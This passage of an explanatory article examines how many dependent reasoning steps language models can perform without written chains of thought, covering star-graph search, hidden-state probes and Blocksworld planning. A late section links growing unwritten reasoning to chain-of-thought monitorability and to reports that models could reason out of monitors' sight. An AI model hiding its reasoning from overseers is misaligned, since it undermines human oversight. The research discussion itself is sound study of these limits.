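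Xu and colleagues attribute that remaining failure to the small model's limited capacity. Saparov and colleagues' networks were also tiny, though, so a training difficulty is at least as likely an explanation.

These results are a reason for caution when interpreting probes for solutions in pretrained models. A language model could in principle have learned to search much deeper than it does on star graphs, because its training text mixes many depths. But a researcher who claims to have decoded the result of such a search should show that the model can also answer correctly at that depth without written steps. This is harder to do for tours and schedules, because nobody knows how many dependent steps a good guess requires. A star graph of the same depth is only a rough guide, since the different lengths of the links in a tour let a model choose sensibly with less search.

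One recent result suggests that models need far fewer written steps than they use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated a single hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B before it answered. This raised its average accuracy on 25 general reasoning tasks from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for a full chain of thought. The model wrote 19 tokens per question instead of 197.

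But they built the direction for each question from that question's own chain of thought, using the states that had produced the right answer when patched in. The rotation therefore gave the model results from a longer written computation, selected using the known answer. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46%. On questions that required calculation, the model still wrote short steps after the rotation. The experiment shows how compactly a hidden state can point to a solution, but not that the model can find the solution in one forward pass.

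### When the model can write the steps

Xu and colleagues also trained models to write out the full path back from the goal. All four Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates, and their average skill was 0.99 or higher even on graphs of 20 steps, the deepest tested. Once the model has written a node, it needs only a single lookup to find the next one.

Writing out text helps a model search only if the text includes the search steps. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) uses star graphs with 25 branches as a hard test for reinforcement learning. The model has to write a path from the start to the goal, so it chooses a branch before it has written anything that could help. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 16 attempts on each of 50 graphs and solved none, although picking the first node at random would find the right branch at least once on nearly half of them. The paper attributes this to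 the model concentrating its attempts on one wrong branch.

Models that reason in writing before they answer can plan much further. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems structured as a star graph, with the table at the centre and each tower of blocks as a branch. The prompt lists in shuffled order which block is on which, so the model has to reconstruct the towers.

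In their smallest problem that combines several kinds of difficulty, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Block 3 has seven blocks above it and block 16 has three. Moving a block out of the way takes two actions, one to lift it off and one to put it on the table. Placing a goal block also takes two. If each tower contains at most one goal block, the shortest plan has

$$2\sum_{b}\text{depth}(b)+2(n-1)$$

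actions, where depth(*b*) is the number of blocks above goal block *b* and *n* is the number of goal blocks. Here that is 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 = 22. Just finding the blocks above block 3 takes seven lookups in a row, which is as many steps as GPT-5.4 managed on star graphs without writing.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. LAMA, a conventional planner that accepts longer plans in return for speed, began to fail or produce increasingly inefficient plans at about 25 goal blocks. An exact planner solved none of the problems within 60 seconds.

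The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the planners search the possible sequences of moves without knowing that the towers are independent. A short program written for these problems could clear one tower after another, and Bohnet and colleagues attribute Gemini's success to breaking the problem up in the same way. The paper also describes the successful plans as matching the theoretical optimum, but in its totals for this series, which runs to 220 goal blocks, about 58% of Gemini's plans were valid and only 21% of the problems got a shortest plan.

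Two changes to the problems made Gemini less reliable. When each tower contained two goal blocks, so that the towers were no longer separate tasks, Gemini still found valid plans about 58% of the time. But it found a shortest plan for only 10% of the problems, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Gemini could also plan when the researchers rewrote the problems as abstract operations on a graph, without mentioning blocks, but it began to fail at about 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150.

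The reasoning grew with the length of the plan, at about 47 tokens per action, or roughly 1,000 tokens for the 22-action example. Bohnet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that Gemini simulates the moves one by one in its chain of thought. The published summaries of its reasoning are consistent with this, since they list the blocks above each goal block before the plan begins. However, the summaries also show the model drafting the plan action by action, which would make the reasoning longer for longer plans even if it had found the towers without writing out any steps.

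The paper also considers whether the model's hidden states place the blocks of one tower close together, which would let the model find the right tower with little search. This could not be tested without access to the hidden states, and the earlier evidence for this kind of arrangement came from graphs that networks had memorised during training.

### Newer models and longer computations

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has overtaken GPT-5.4 as the strongest model tested without written steps. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, it solved maths problems without writing out steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the ability to reason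 without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

The time a student needs to solve a problem doesn't convert into steps of lookahead. A problem can take a student 40 minutes because it needs an unfamiliar theorem, which a model may recall. Still, a nearly sevenfold increase makes it risky to treat GPT-5.4's seven steps as a limit for current models.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change to OpenAI's architecture that lets its models do more computation before producing each token of a chain of thought. Xu and colleagues' limits apply to models that run through their layers once per token. A model that repeats some of its computation could complete more dependent steps without writing them out.

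Researchers are already looking for search in models that reason through a series of hidden states instead of written tokens. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) argues that such models discover a search procedure that they can repeat, and that it carries over to greater depths. To identify the procedure, the paper compares the successive hidden states with the sets of nodes that a textbook search would reach. A forward search from the start node *r* has the *frontiers*

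$$F_0=\{r\},\qquad F_{d+1}=\{v:\ \text{an edge leads from some } u\in F_d \text{ to } v\}.$$

On the earlier star graph, with edges pointing outwards from node 7, a forward search would have the frontiers {2, 5, 3}, then {9, 1, 10}, then {4, 8, 6}. A backward search from node 8 would go through {1} and then {5}. The comparison tests whether graphs with similar frontiers also produce similar hidden states at the corresponding step. Like a probe score, a match is only a correlation, but it covers the whole sequence of a search, not just the result.
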